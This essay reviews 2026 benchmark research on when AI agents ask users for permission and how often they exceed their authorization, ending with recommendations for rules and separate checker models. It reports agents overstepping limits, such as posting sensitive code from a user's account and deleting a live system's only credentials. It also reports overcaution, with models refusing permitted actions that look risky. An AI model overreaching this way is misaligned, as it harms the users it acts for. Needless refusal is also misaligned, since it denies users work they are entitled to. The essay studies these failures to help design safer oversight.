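So far the models had only judged actions that somebody else proposed. Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, gave the models 15 simulated tools and let them get on with it. They could stop and ask the user at any point. Every model did so less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. These are six of the ten:

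| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

When judging, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more than any other model did, so a company choosing a model by that score would have picked the one whose caution decreased most in use.

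The gap has several possible causes. When judging, the model saw the proposed action and a list of responses that included asking for permission, but when acting, it had to come up with the action itself from a prompt that never mentioned permission. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A model that chooses its own action can also ask less without overreaching, by picking a milder action that doesn't require asking. That probably explains only part of the drop. On the 29 scenarios where a close comparison was possible, models used the proposed tool in 60–84% of runs, and two reviewers who checked a sample of these calls estimated that about 95% carried out the intended action.

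Pochampally also answered 227 questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action" to see what the model did next. When the model had simply asked for permission, it acted in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, it acted only a third of the time, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when. Priya's assistant should therefore avoid messages like "Shall I cancel this now, or wait until the end of the month?" if it offers her a single "Approve" button.

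Models did far better when they had a written rule. Three of them (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) judged 96 invented cases in which a stated policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their mistakes were needless questions. They also decided correctly at all 17 points tested in simulated retail tasks with working tools.

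So these models can follow a rule about asking if they are given one. But the cases were short, and the policy always determined the right answer. A model could perfectly follow a less specific rule, such as "Allow low-risk actions", and still disagree with Priya about which risks are low.

### How often agents overreach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures overreach with AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks expanded from 44 real cases in which an AI agent went beyond its user's instruction. Each task specifies the instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more acts that would exceed it. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

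The test environment doesn't block the forbidden act, but the agent can always finish the task without doing it. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Models that finished more tasks didn't overreach less. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, though GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

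Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go too far in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure on agents to repeat them, so the rate for ordinary errands could be much lower. They acknowledge that public reports may not reflect everyday use. They may also have missed some overreach, because they counted only the acts they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, whereas Priya's assistant runs all year. When they repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs produced at least one overreach.

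The pressures are ordinary. One is an old instruction that no longer applies, such as Priya's request to renew the insurance on a car she has since sold. Another is an item related to the task but outside it, such as a second unused subscription when she asked about only one. A third is a standing setting that conflicts with a current instruction. A fourth is so much material that the agent loses track of a limit it was given early on, which is apparently what happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

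In matched comparisons, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures like these and in 17.6% of runs where an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Security tests against attackers would therefore miss much of the problem. Tests that measure only harm would also miss much of it, because over a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden act caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

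### Whether asking helped

Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The counts that Zhang and colleagues publish give these figures for each model:

| Model | Overreached, all runs | Asked before finishing | Overreached when it asked | Overreached when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 43.2% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
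| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 45.6% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 25.9% |

The link held after adjusting for model, harness, effort and task subject. But it doesn't prove that asking prevented anything, since agents may ask more in tasks where the limit is easier to see.

The timing of the questions suggests that asking early could prevent more overreach than these averages imply. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overreach, the agent asked nothing until after its first forbidden act. In the other 2,034 runs with a question, the agent asked before it had overreached, and it went on to overreach in only 99 of them (4.9%). This comparison makes asking early look more effective than it is, because a run that went wrong in its first minute had no chance to count as one in which the agent asked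 in time. Still, many of the questions came too late to be requests for permission, as Robb said of Muse's question about his keyboard.

The simulated user was also far more attentive than a real one, because it had instructions to refuse every forbidden act the agent proposed. A tired user might have said yes, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

### The opposite mistake

AuthorizationBench can't detect an agent that asks too much. An agent that checked every step with the simulated user would get a perfect score if it still finished the task, even though so many questions would exasperate Priya. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies of permission checks, which almost always leave out how often a check blocks legitimate work. Without that measurement, a check that stops every attack by denying every action would look successful.

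Pochampally summarises two benchmarks that do test whether models block authorised actions, and both found that they often do. AgentBoundary varies how risky an action looks separately from whether the agent has permission for it. Models were good at blocking unauthorised actions, but they often refused permitted ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models judged proposed actions and wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

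Coding agents have shown the reverse. SmarterArticles describes a benchmark by Yubin Qu and colleagues that opens with a cleanup job in which Claude Code deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of a live system's credentials.

These findings are easier to reconcile if judging an action and carrying out a task are different activities. SteerBench-Work had models judge actions they were shown, and DelegationBench also found models more inclined to ask in that setting. Qu's agents were carrying out a task. This can't be the whole explanation, because models erred in both directions even within DelegationBench's judging task. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators wouldn't have, and declined to act in 19.4% of those where they would. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. A company that simply makes its model more cautious may get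 fewer unwanted actions but more failures to act when it should.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the user, and even the best-scoring model in PROACTIVITY-GYM matched the simulated user's preference only about half the time.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are already being replaced. AuthorizationBench covers the four models in the table above. DelegationBench covers five models from OpenAI (three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open models), two each from Anthropic and Google, and a preview of Qwen 3.6. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from most of ChatGPT on 23 December. Neither paper includes results for any GPT-6 model or for Claude Opus 5.5, although Zhang and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to help build some tasks and to score the runs.

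Newer models may well do better, but AuthorizationBench gives no reason to expect this from greater capability alone. Among the models it tested, success at the tasks was unrelated to how often they overreached. Both teams have released their tasks and code, so testing newer models would be fairly easy.

### Judgment, rules or a separate check

I don't think a company should leave the decision to ask entirely to the model doing the work. In the middle of a task, a model asks less often than it would if it were simply shown the action, and when it does ask, it has often already gone too far. Its judgment is still necessary for noticing that something needs doing and for handling cases that no rule covers.

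Models followed written rules well, so adding them is the easiest improvement. A company could turn each menu setting into sentences that the model reads before it acts, such as "Ask before you answer an invitation from a friend." Priya should be able to read and change the same sentences. But a rule that exists only in the model's context can get lost, as Yue's apparently did. The few rules that matter most to Priya, such as a ban on reading private messages, should be enforced by software that blocks the action even if the model attempts it.

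For the rest, a separate check seems promising. If models ask more when judging a proposed action than when carrying it out, a company can have a second model judge each action before it happens. Claude Code works this way, and OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act. DelegationBench supports the idea only indirectly, because it never tested a check in operation and doesn't show why judging made models more cautious. Results also varied widely between question formats, so a checker's behavior may depend on how its designers phrase the question.

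The checker would probably work best with a specific rule. To judge whether accepting the dinner is "low-risk", it has to infer what Priya meant in March, and a second model may do that no better than the first. The checker can apply the rule about invitations just by recognising that the message comes from a friend.
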